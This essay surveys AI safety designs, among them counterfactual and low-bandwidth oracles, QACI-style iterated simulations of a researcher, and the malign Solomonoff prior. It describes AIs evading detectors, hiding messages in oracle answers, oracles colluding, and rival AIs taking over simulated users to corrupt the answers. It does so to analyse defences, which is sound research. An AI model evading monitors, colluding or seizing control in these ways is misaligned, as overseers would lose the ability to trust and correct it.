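A commenter on Armstrong's analysis suggested instead that the laboratory build a physical detector for unaligned AI. A computer powerful enough to simulate the whole world apart from itself would then simulate the detector too. If the simulated detector went off, the computer would return an error message rather than an answer. It could also search the simulated world directly for signs that only an advanced AI would leave, such as machines built from individual molecules.

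If 10% of simulated worlds contained an unaligned AI and the detector caught 99% of those worlds, about 0.1% of the remaining worlds would still contain one. But an AI that wants its message to get through has a reason to evade the detector, so the AIs that remain would tend to be the best at hiding. False alarms also make the answers less representative. If people invented molecular machines themselves, the program would return an error, and the laboratory would learn nothing about futures with that kind of progress.

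The commenter also considered searching the simulation for anything reasoning about how to influence the oracle's output. This search would flag the laboratory's staff when they typed up the results of a simulated medical trial, because they do so only to inform people outside the simulation. The program could exempt anything that thinks with neurons, but an AI could then build a copy of itself out of neurons. The proposal also assumes an exact description of the simulated world, which an oracle trained to predict one number or one document doesn't provide.

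### Short answers and long texts

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list that people have checked in advance. An AI can't send a detailed design through a choice between "yes" and "no", for example. People always read the oracle's answer, and it earns its reward in the world where they act on it.

If an AI answers by choosing from a list of 32 options, which is five bits of information, its choice is at most 32 times as likely to cause a disaster as a random choice from the list would be. If a random choice had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the AI's choice would have at most a 32-in-a-million chance. For a text of a thousand bits, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so this limit provides no protection.

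Short answers can still do some harm. One contest entry proposed asking the oracle to choose the best course of action from a list and rewarding it according to the results. The discussion in *Contest* points out that if an unaligned AI is about to arise, the oracle might avoid the option that would stop that AI. The AI could then take over and give the oracle the maximum reward. The AI acts in the world where people read the answer, so it doesn't need to care about a different course of events.

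Several short answers can also combine into a long one. Suppose five bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. A laboratory might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the two halves could be safe separately but dangerous together, and they recommend scoring the first oracle before running the second. Armstrong later found that even causal oracles can collude if they answer in turn and each sees the earlier answers. If they answer simultaneously and in isolation, he considers them safe.

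Some research questions can be answered briefly. In *Contest*, Armstrong describes a laboratory that asks a low-bandwidth oracle to pick one of a million AI safety projects. The laboratory funds that project and another chosen at random, and rewards the oracle if its choice does better over the following year. The answer takes only 20 bits, but people still have to do the research. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best counterfactual questions in the contest asked what people would have achieved if they had done the work. Wei Dai won the prize for these questions, and one of his entries asked for the best future posts on the Alignment Forum. Such requests save far more work, but they need long answers, which can carry an AI's message.

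### What a trained oracle learns to predict

All these designs assume that the oracle maximises the reward the laboratory chose. Rubi and Johannes consider what a model might learn instead. If developers train a model on historical records, its answers could not have affected the recorded outcomes, so a model that predicts what will happen after people read its answer fits the records just as well as one that predicts what would happen if nobody read it. Developers can't tell from the training data which of the two they have produced.

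Training on erasures would help separate the two, but it is slow. With a 1% chance of erasure, collecting 10,000 scored answers would take about a million questions. People are also likely to ask important questions again in different words, so a hidden answer may be scored in a world where people read almost the same answer another time.

Even an oracle that learns the intended rule can be affected by other oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Suppose a chip would cost $70 if nobody saw a forecast, and $40 plus 60% of the forecast if somebody did. One oracle alone would predict $70. With two, each predicts the price that would result from people reading the other's forecast, and the two forecasts match only at about $100, the same self-fulfilling forecast that the erasures were supposed to prevent.

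To rule this out, the oracle would have to predict a world in which oracles can't exist. Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train one to do this, since no laboratory can create such a world and score the oracle's answers against it. They add that the answers would be less useful for some purposes, because people in a world without AI might still produce good alignment research but wouldn't work out good policies for delaying AI. As a compromise, the oracle could predict what would happen if people had read the output of a much simpler, fixed predictor instead of the oracle's answer. The predicted world would then be closer to the real one, and the oracle would have no self-fulfilling forecast to search for, provided it can't influence the choice of the simpler predictor.

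Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that ignores every effect of its own answers, but they don't expect ordinary training to produce one and don't know how to make it more likely. Trial and error is especially unhelpful for messages from a future AI, because an erasure can't test how an oracle behaves during a takeover by an unaligned AI unless the takeover happens before the oracle gets its score. By then the laboratory may no longer be able to retrain the oracle.

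## Simulating the same researcher over a short interval again and again

A simulated future that ends tonight leaves little time for a rival to arise, but also little time for a researcher to discover anything. To get more research without simulating a later date, one can simulate a researcher for a single day, give the resulting notes to a fresh simulation of the same person on the same day, and repeat. Ten thousand rounds provide about 27 years of work, but the date inside the simulation never gets past tomorrow morning. Asking a predictive model for a paper from 27 years ahead would instead expose the laboratory to whatever other AI projects do in that time.

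An older proposal instead gets the extra time by letting one simulated person think for as long as they like in a world with nobody else.

### Deliberation in an isolated world

Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a procedure for working out what is good, instead of a list of values. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, turned this idea into an exact mathematical goal. Christiano did not consider the goal an adequate solution, but it was the first precise one he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

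The definition starts with a mathematical description of one person's brain and connects it to an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory. The person thinks for as long as they like, then outputs a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. The person decides what earns a high number, and might simulate the AI and score its conduct.

The AI only has to reason about the likely result of this calculation, not run it. For example, people can guess that the person would disapprove of torture, so an AI that reasons as well as people should be able to as well. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's short summary of the idea, doubted this. If the definition contained only a scrambled code from which unlimited computing could recover the brain data, it would describe the same person, but a real AI could infer nothing about torture from it. Christiano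 answered that the AI could learn how people think by watching them or asking them.

Christiano expected the person to begin by building a pleasant environment and a community to work with. Its members could be copies of the person, simulations of other people, or people reconstructed from "simulations of worlds like Earth". Since nothing exists outside this environment, any rival would have to arise within it. A simulated Earth that runs long enough may develop its own AI projects, and a person with unlimited computing power could also build an unaligned AI by mistake.

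According to the discussion of Christiano's summary, the AI that will act on the simulated person's output could also influence that person if they try to predict what it will do. One commenter therefore wanted the person's program to take no input and to avoid running this or any other unaligned AI. Christiano expected the people inside to simulate the AI eventually, since that is how they would control it. He also wanted them to be able to run programs for any length of time. A safety cutoff after, say, a million years of computing would prevent accidental infinite loops but would also limit what they could work out.

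The isolated world is also very unlike any a real person has lived in. Commenters worried that the simulated person might become resentful, lose their sanity or gradually change their values. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) adds that small modelling choices, such as whether the person gets hungry, could change the conclusions they reach after centuries of reflection. Nobody can test these choices by putting a real person through the same experience.

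### A researcher who wakes up on the same day

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggests a version set in the ordinary world. The simulated researcher wakes up at the same moment again and again, as in the film *Groundhog Day*, with a written record of all their earlier work but no memory of doing it. In a more practical version, the starting date moves forward with the real date.

Predictions are easier to check when the AI simulates the same researcher over a short interval each time. It can occasionally give the real researcher the same notes and compare what the researcher writes with its prediction. It can't do that with a researcher from 2040 or one who has lived alone with an infinite computer.

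However, the simulated world now includes the researcher's rivals, and an unaligned AI could take over during the simulated day. Kosoy considers this a less serious problem than a takeover at some point in the next few decades. She adds that the danger is smaller still if the AI running the simulation has enough information about the present world to predict confidently whether a takeover will happen that day.

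### Question-answer counterfactual intervals

Tamsin Leake, of the alignment research group Orthogonal, developed a more formal version called QACI. The letters stand for "question-answer counterfactual interval", according to Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*. Taken together, Leake's early accounts of the plan describe these steps:

1. A program generates a gigabyte of random data, called the question, and shows it to the user.
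2. The user spends a day with the file and then saves another file, called the answer. The AI's code makes it do nothing until this file arrives.
3. The AI works out what the answer would have been if the question had been "what should the utility function be?", followed by enough spaces to fill a gigabyte. (A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes.) The AI then tries to maximise the function in that imagined answer.

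The AI uses the two files as coordinates to identify which person, place and day to consider. The random data gives the user no information, and the contents of the real answer hardly matter. The user knows the whole plan in advance, so if a copy of her opens the file and finds readable text instead of random data, she will realise that she is in an imagined interval.

Since nobody can define human values in a day, the copy may return a mathematical expression that calls for another run of the interval, with her notes as the new question. The next copy reads the notes, adds to them and passes them on. The chain ends when a copy returns a finished function.

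The copies can't read everything that earlier ones wrote. A one-gigabyte file holds roughly 170 million English words, and a person reading 200 words a minute for eight hours gets through 96,000, or less than 0.1% of it. Leake suggests that the file could include software, improved in each round, that helps the next copy find what she needs.

### When a rival answers instead

One reader of Leake's proposal described how a rival could spoil the chain. Many rounds in, someone else in the simulated world launches an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. This AI realises it is in a simulation, breaks into the user's computer and returns an answer telling the real AI to make as many paperclips as possible.

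An AI that arose in the simulation could discover that it was simulated from the question file, which would contain readable notes instead of random data. It would also need to care about paperclips outside its own world, just as a future AI that bribes an oracle has to care about a different course of events. Leake accepted that this could happen and could only hope that it never would during any simulated day.

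As with the predicted paper from 2040, better predictions don't help, because an accurate one would reproduce the rival's answer.

Suppose each interval has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of a takeover. The chance that 10,000 intervals all pass without one is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%,

so there is a 63% chance that a rival takes over at least once. One takeover may be enough, because every later copy starts from the notes that the rival left.

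But if every round replays exactly the same outside events, the rounds aren't independent, and a takeover happens either in all of them or in none. The chance of a takeover is then 1 in 10,000 for the whole chain, however long it is.

### How much of the day changes between rounds

The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases. A rival that launches an AI at three in the afternoon has usually been preparing for months, and every round starts from the same morning, so much of what decides whether it launches has happened before the round begins. The rest depends on events that could go differently each time the day is simulated, such as whether a tired engineer notices a fault.

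Let s be the share of the 1-in-10,000 risk that depends on events before the interval starts. The remaining share, 1 − s, depends on chance events that each round draws afresh. If the two parts are independent, the chance of at least one takeover in n rounds is

1 − (1 − s/10,000) × (1 − (1 − s)/10,000)^n.

| Share of the risk settled before the interval | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
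| None | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 63% |
| All | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Even a small amount of new risk in each round adds up over a long chain. For a chain of a million rounds to have a good chance of success, a laboratory would need more than 99% of the risk to be settled before the chain starts.

QACI has an advantage here over Kosoy's version because its real interval is already over when the AI starts. If no takeover happened on the real day, the laboratory can rule out most of the risk that was settled that morning. The remaining risks are the part redrawn in each simulation and a real takeover that nobody noticed. The laboratory can't rule out risk this way if the researcher keeps restarting in the present, because the real day hasn't finished yet.

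Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* considers all the futures that could follow once the new question is in place, each weighted by its probability, rather than replaying the real day exactly. A query therefore returns a distribution over answers. If a rival has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over, its answers have a total weight of 1 in 10,000 in that round.

The rival's influence depends heavily on how the next step uses the distribution of answers. If that step takes the single most probable answer, an AI that always wrote the same text could supply it, as in the oracle example. Averaging over the answers would keep the rival's influence in that round small. Leake and Persson give the program that processes the answers the whole distribution so that it can reject invalid ones, but somebody still has to write a test that a rival's answer would fail.

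The user's own actions can also change the outside world. A copy who has read 5,000 rounds of notes may phone a colleague, search the internet for something unusual or test an AI design that no earlier copy had thought of. The call or the search might alert a rival. The test could create an unaligned AI in the user's own office, and this becomes more likely as the notes become more advanced, so a chain that was safe for its first thousand rounds may not be safe for its next thousand. Disconnecting the user's computer from the network would reduce her effect on rivals, but would cut her off from much of the information that makes a realistic interval useful.

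Even a user who contacts nobody has some effect, because a different file changes what she types and when she gets up for coffee. Small differences like these can grow, as they do in weather forecasts, so they could affect a rival's launch over six months but are unlikely to within a day.

### Longer or shorter intervals

Leake has suggested that the method could be extended to longer intervals and larger groups of people. A group working for six months could achieve far more in each round than one person in a day, but a rival would also have six months to act.

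If the daily risk were constant and it were redrawn independently each round, the length of the interval wouldn't matter. 10,000 one-day rounds and 100 rounds of 100 days both contain 10,000 days of risk. Restarting would still help, because it keeps the risk at today's level, while the risk in a continuous future would probably rise.

In practice, short intervals also give rivals less time to build an AI and take over. A rival that needs at least three months to build a working AI can't take over in any round of a one-day interval, but it might near the end of a 100-day one. Only projects that are almost ready when the one-day interval begins are a threat during it.

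The disadvantage is that each new copy has to catch up by reading the notes. If this takes three hours, a copy that works for one eight-hour day loses more than a third of its time, while a copy that works for 100 days loses almost nothing. A laboratory using one-day intervals therefore needs more simulated days in total to get the same amount of new research.

### Asking a thousand copies

The reader who described the paperclip AI also pointed out that ordinary accidents would become likely over millions of rounds. A truck might hit the user during a walk, or she might drop a cup on her keyboard and send a meaningless answer. To handle this, Leake proposed asking a thousand copies slightly different questions in each round and combining their answers, discarding any that were missing or garbled.

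This works well for accidents. If each copy has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident, at least one copy has one in about 10% of rounds, but there is almost no chance that half the copies do. A meaningless answer is also easy to spot, because an accident does nothing to make the text look sensible.

Takeovers are harder to deal with. If outside events are the same for every copy, the same AI may take over in all thousand simulated worlds, leaving no honest answers for comparison. If each copy's risk is independent, a rival AI will usually control only one copy. It can reach the other 999 simulations only through the text it writes, so the copies in them could outvote it on a yes-or-no question.

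But research notes, unlike yes-or-no answers, need a reader to decide which are good, and a very capable AI might write notes that persuade the reader or exploit a flaw in the program that combines the answers. Using a thousand copies also creates many more opportunities for a takeover. Ten thousand rounds would contain ten million intervals, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a takeover, about a thousand would return a rival's answer. The check would have to catch every answer that could mislead the later copies. Leake suggested that the copies might detect a takeover by checking one another, but thought this would probably fail because the AI could compromise them too.

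### Finding the real interval among false copies

QACI also has to identify the right day in the right world. Two gigabytes of random data will almost certainly never match by coincidence, but a later AI could copy the original file any number of times and pair each copy with a simulated user who gives the answers the AI wants. If the definition gave equal weight to the real interval and 999,999 false ones, the real user would have a one-in-a-million share of the decision.

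To locate the file, the definition uses pairs of functions. One function takes a complete description of the world and separates the file from everything else. The other puts a different file back and returns the altered world. A pair counts only if it works for every possible file of the same length, and pairs that are simpler and faster to compute get more weight. The definition also gives more weight to altered worlds whose past closely resembles the real one's, so that changing the file doesn't change history. Leake has noted that if the file comes from quantum randomness, inserting a new question could mean looking at a branch of the universe in which the random process produced that text.

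An earlier account, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, recognised that hostile AIs could come to control most of the simple ways of locating an interval. It proposed strongly favouring intervals that helped cause the AI to exist, because no later copy could have done so.

Leake and Persson use the order of events more directly. Of the moments when a pair of functions finds the file, they choose those closest in time, so that later copies can't displace the original. They also add two large records of the world, both from before the AI starts. The question has to appear between them, while the answer only has to come after the question.

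Each answer must also include a long code calculated from both the answer and the question, so that an unrelated file doesn't count as a reply. The code doesn't keep out a rival that has taken over the user's computer during the interval, because the rival can read the question and calculate the code itself. Choosing the closest moment doesn't help against such a rival either, and may even favour one that replies before the user has finished.

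### Isolation or realism

Christiano's isolated world avoids most of these difficulties. It has no outside world whose day must be resampled and no network through which a rival could reach the user. A dangerous AI can still arise there, but only through the actions of the people inside, so they can reduce the risk by being careful. In QACI, even a perfectly careful user can lose control of her answer because of what strangers do.

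Simulating a short, realistic interval is more likely to predict what a real person would write. The researcher sits at her own desk, knows how an ordinary day feels and has colleagues without having to build them. One day also strains her far less than centuries alone would. But the ten-thousandth round is not an ordinary day, because she opens a file written by thousands of copies of herself. A commenter on QACI worried that the AI would have to reason about increasingly strange hypothetical situations, and that the mathematics might handle them badly.

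A laboratory could try to combine the two by simulating only a sealed room with a desk, a computer and a stored copy of the internet. The real researcher could spend a few days in an identical room, which would allow Kosoy's comparisons. Rivals could not enter the simulated room, though the researcher could still build a dangerous AI there. The laboratory would have to define where the simulation stops, which is difficult in QACI because its mathematical model covers the whole universe, and the user has to be located inside it.

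Christiano and Leake both later revised their ideas. Christiano wrote that newer proposals had mostly replaced the part that models a brain, and many other details had changed. Leake and Persson's version of QACI no longer uses the real answer as a coordinate, and its chain produces scores for the AI's possible actions instead of a utility function. Leake has also described a possible successor, QACI 2, which would identify the user as whoever is interacting with the AI's computer, without using the gigabyte of random data. This would make the right person easier to find, but wouldn't by itself protect her from a rival in the same world.

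## Agents inside the hypotheses of an ideal predictor

QACI gives more weight to simpler ways of finding the user's file, and hostile AIs might come to control many of them. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, may have a similar weakness. It weights every possible explanation of its data by simplicity, and some of those explanations contain agents. These agents arise inside a hypothesis about where the predictor's data come from, whereas a rival, or a future AI that sends messages through an oracle, would arise in a simulated future of our own world.

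### Weighting programs by their length

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff invented the method in the 1960s, according to Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*. The predictor receives a string of 0s and 1s, such as the output of a camera, and gives probabilities for the next bit. Its hypotheses are all the programs, in some fixed programming language, whose output begins with the data so far. A program of L bits gets a weight of 2^−L, so the total weight of a string x is

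M(x) = the sum of 2^−L over every program whose output begins with x.

The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Suppose only two programs fit the data, a 100-bit one that outputs 1 next and a 103-bit one that outputs 0. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9. A program that is 20 bits shorter than another has about a million times the weight.

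A program's running time doesn't affect how much weight the ideal predictor gives it. To predict what somebody will type next, a program could simulate the person, the whole Earth or the entire universe from its beginning. The universe simulation would take the longest to run, but its program may well be the shortest. In a 2022 post, Charlie Steiner estimates that listing the state of the Earth's electrons would take about 10^51 bits, while the laws of the universe might take only a few hundred. The program simulating the universe also has to specify where in it to find the data.

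### Christiano's argument

In 2016, Christiano argued that agents could exploit this preference for short programs:

1. Some short programs simulate entire universes.
2. Intelligent agents may evolve in some of these universes and come to control much of them.
3. The agents may work out that somebody's predictor uses their universe as a hypothesis, and which part of it the program reads out as a prediction.
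4. They may make that part match the predictor's data until their program has a large share of the weight, then change it when the prediction will affect an important decision.

People who accept the argument call the Solomonoff prior "malign". Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, illustrates the third step with a program that simulates our universe. Every hour from the year 2100, the program outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could control the output by moving iron.

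Asking only about the near future can exclude an AI that would arise next year, but not agents in another universe. Those agents may have had billions of simulated years to prepare before the program outputs its first bit.

### Whether such universes are simple enough

For the first two steps, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. He allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the method of reading out data, and rounds the total up to 16 bytes. He estimates that any program that fits the data behind an important decision would need at least a megabyte, so the agents' universe would be a tiny part of it.

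The figure for the rules assumes a programming language that happens to suit the game, and the rules took 96 bytes in another language. The figure for the starting pattern is much less certain, because nobody has shown that any pattern in an 8-by-8 square leads to intelligent life. If life needed a 1,000-byte pattern, the program would be almost 8,000 bits longer. Xu accepts that the whole universe might take anywhere from 10 to 1,000 bytes.

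The program also has to start reading after the agents have evolved. Specifying an arbitrary moment among 10^100 takes about 332 bits. Specifying a round number takes far fewer, so the agents could wait until a moment that has a short description.

### Whether the agents could control the output

Critics object to the third step because nothing in the simulated universe depends on the program's output. The universe's inhabitants can't detect the output or learn whether an attempt to change it has worked, so a rational civilisation might never try.

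Christiano accepts that the agents would be guessing how data is read from their universe. He expects them to work out the simplest ways of reading it and use many of those ways at once. He also points out that the honest program, which simulates our universe and reads the real camera, has a similar problem. Hardly any programs that simulate our universe output the pixels of that particular camera, and nobody built the camera to be easy to locate.

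The agents also need a reason to care about other universes. If only one civilisation in a thousand tries to influence predictors, this adds just 10 bits to the length of the hypothesis's description. If many try, their aims may conflict and their efforts may cancel out. Xu replies that a hundred equally influential civilisations could each act with a 1% chance, so that they rarely interfere with each other.

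To match the data, the agents have to simulate the world that contains the predictor. They can't simulate all of Solomonoff induction, because that calculation includes their own universe. Steiner answers that they can stop the simulation just before somebody first uses the predictor, since by then they know what data it will receive.

### Bits saved and bits spent

The fourth step depends on whether the agents' programs are short enough to compete with the honest one. The honest program has to pick out our camera from N places that a program could read. The agents care only about the n places that supply data to an important predictor, so they save

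log₂(N / n) bits.

Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the agents, and that one decision in a thousand is important, which together account for 30 to 40 bits of the saving. But his 16-byte universe takes 128 bits to specify, so the agents also have to save a lot by ignoring places with no predictor. A saving of that size is possible, because picking out one of the roughly 10^185 smallest physically meaningful volumes in the observable universe would take about 615 bits.

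If 128 bits is the agents' only extra cost, the result depends on the total saving:

| Bits the agents save | Weight of their programs compared with the honest one |
|---|---|
| 40 | About 1 to 3 × 10^26 |
| 118 | About 1 to 1,000 |
| 128 | Equal |
| 138 | About 1,000 to 1 |

A difference of 20 bits raises the agents' share of the weight from negligible to nearly all of it. The estimates are uncertain by hundreds of bits, so we can't tell from them whether the prior is malign.

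Steiner concludes that the answer depends on how many people use such predictors. The first person in a universe to use one for a crucial decision is easy to single out, which makes n small. If every similar observer uses one, n equals N and the saving disappears.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a related argument from Wei Dai. If a civilisation ran a trillion simulations of our planet, together they might outweigh the real planet, because each could take about as many bits to locate as the original. But if specifying one of the trillion takes an extra 40 bits, all of them together count for no more than a single simulation would without those bits.

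Wyeth used to think that if good reasoning assigns a high probability to being in a simulation, people should too. He now believes Solomonoff induction makes a mistake that people wouldn't. It treats the predictor as outside the world, so its data could as easily come from the inside of a star as from a robot's camera. People know that somebody built the predictor, which rules out the star. A program that just models the real world needs extra bits to specify this fact, while the agents' program avoids most of those bits because the agents target only decision-makers. Wyeth still guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, since the agents' universe would have to meet so many conditions.

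### What the limit on total error leaves open

A standard theorem limits how much a Solomonoff predictor can ever get wrong. Suppose a program of K bits really does generate the data. That program always contributes 2^−K to the total weight, so M(x) ≥ 2^−K and therefore

−log₂ M(x) ≤ K.

The left-hand side is an upper limit on the predictor's total error. When the predictor gives probability q to the bit that occurs, its error is log₂(1/q), which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. Schmidhuber (2002) states the more general fact behind this limit, that M is at least as large as any computable prior, up to a constant factor.

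If K is a megabyte, or 8 million bits, the limit allows about 800,000 errors of 10 bits each. It doesn't restrict when they occur or how much harm each does. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, for example, people ask a predictor what somebody in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. They act on the answer immediately, so they would learn about an error only a year after acting on it.

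A reviewer of Xu's post argued that enough data must remove the agents' influence, because any program that outputs a wrong bit is eliminated. A commenter replied that the agents could predict accurately until an important decision that nobody can get feedback on. Until then, their program fits the data as well as the correct one, so more data doesn't reduce its share of the weight. The theorem also assumes that some program generates the data, which may be false if the world reacts to the predictor's output, since no program can compute that output.

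Suppose the agents' programs hold half the weight, divided equally between those that will make a false prediction at the first important decision, those that will make one at the second, and so on up to the tenth. The chance of a false prediction at the first decision is 5%. If the predictor makes no mistakes at the first nine decisions, the chance rises to 9% at the tenth. The agents' programs then hold only 9% of the remaining weight, but all of it supports a false prediction at that decision.

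Wyeth expects important moments to become rarer, because only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. The predictor should therefore eventually learn that nobody will interfere, but this could take many years.

### A predictor that believes it is in a simulation

Hubinger and colleagues raise the related worry that a predictive model may come to base its predictions on the hypothesis that a future AI is simulating it. If the AI controls everything the model observes, the most accurate prediction is whatever the AI will show it next. The simulator could be an AI that arises later in our own world, so this worry doesn't require other universes. Asking about a nearer date offers little protection, because the AI could simulate a model being asked about tomorrow.

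*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives an example that doesn't involve Solomonoff induction. Humanity has to choose between fighting a neighbouring alien civilisation and giving up territory, and asks an oracle how likely its president is to approve of each choice ten years later. The oracle reasons that simulating its own inputs takes little compute, so there may be many more simulated oracles facing this question than real ones. It also reasons that the simulators probably favour the aliens and would therefore show it a president who regrets going to war.

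Suppose there are 999 simulated cases for each real one. In the real case, the president would approve of war with 90% probability and of giving up territory with 30% probability. In the simulations, the president always regrets war and always approves of giving up territory. The oracle's probability of approval is then 0.09% for war and 99.93% for giving up territory, so people who follow its answers will make the wrong choice.

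The oracle and the people it advises may reasonably disagree about whether they are in a simulation. A simulation made to influence the oracle needs to generate only the oracle's inputs, so a farmer on the border has better reason than the oracle to think he is real.

Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was to ask for probabilities without considering how much depends on the decision in each case. If the real decision matters a million times as much as each simulated one, the real case gets about 99.9% of the weight, and war is the better choice. But developers usually train a predictor to be accurate about what it will observe, which doesn't reward it for weighting cases by their importance. Matolcsi doubts that any of this will matter in the near future.

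### Predictors with limited computation

No real predictor can run every program, let alone simulate universes for billions of years, so Steiner regards the argument as mostly a curiosity. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate last edited in February 2026, lists his post as "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." A neural network of fixed size can't run the agents' universe, so the agents have little to gain by trying to influence the network.

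Penalising programs for running time also makes the agents' task harder. Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which favours data that a program can compute quickly. In Xu's description, the penalty is the logarithm of the running time, so a program that takes 10^100 steps would be penalised about 332 bits, and one that takes a million steps about 20. The 312-bit difference could offset much of what the agents save.

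A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested going further and considering only programs below a fixed length and running time. The resulting predictor is computable and has a similar limit on its total error, measured against the best program that meets both restrictions. Another commenter objected that such a cutoff would usually exclude our universe too. They argued that the best remaining program might be an efficient prediction method with its own goals that could wait for the right moment to make a false prediction, and offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of why the limit on total error would prevent that.

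Agents inside a hypothesis benefit if the predictor uses a programming language in which the program for their universe is short. Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer worries about the choice of language by saying that predictors using different languages will agree once they have enough data. But Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that computable approximations don't always converge in this way, so more data may not correct an unlucky choice of language.

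In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy argues that a powerful predictor could be vulnerable without simulating another universe. It might reason about which civilisations are common and what they want, as people reason about stars they can't simulate. She thinks the danger requires only this ability, a preference for simple explanations, and hypotheses that refer directly to the predictor's own inputs. Steiner doubts that anyone could work out what such agents want without running their program. A participant in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* observes that good reasoning doesn't always favour fast computations, since physicists accept theories that would take enormous computation to simulate.

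To remedy this, Xu proposes choosing the predictor's programming language using very precise historical data, so that agents would have to simulate that history in detail to find out which language to aim for. Kosoy would instead use hypotheses that describe a world with the predictor inside it, so that the honest program needs fewer bits to locate the camera. A commenter replied that this removes only one of the agents' advantages, because they would still gain by concentrating on the predictions that matter most.
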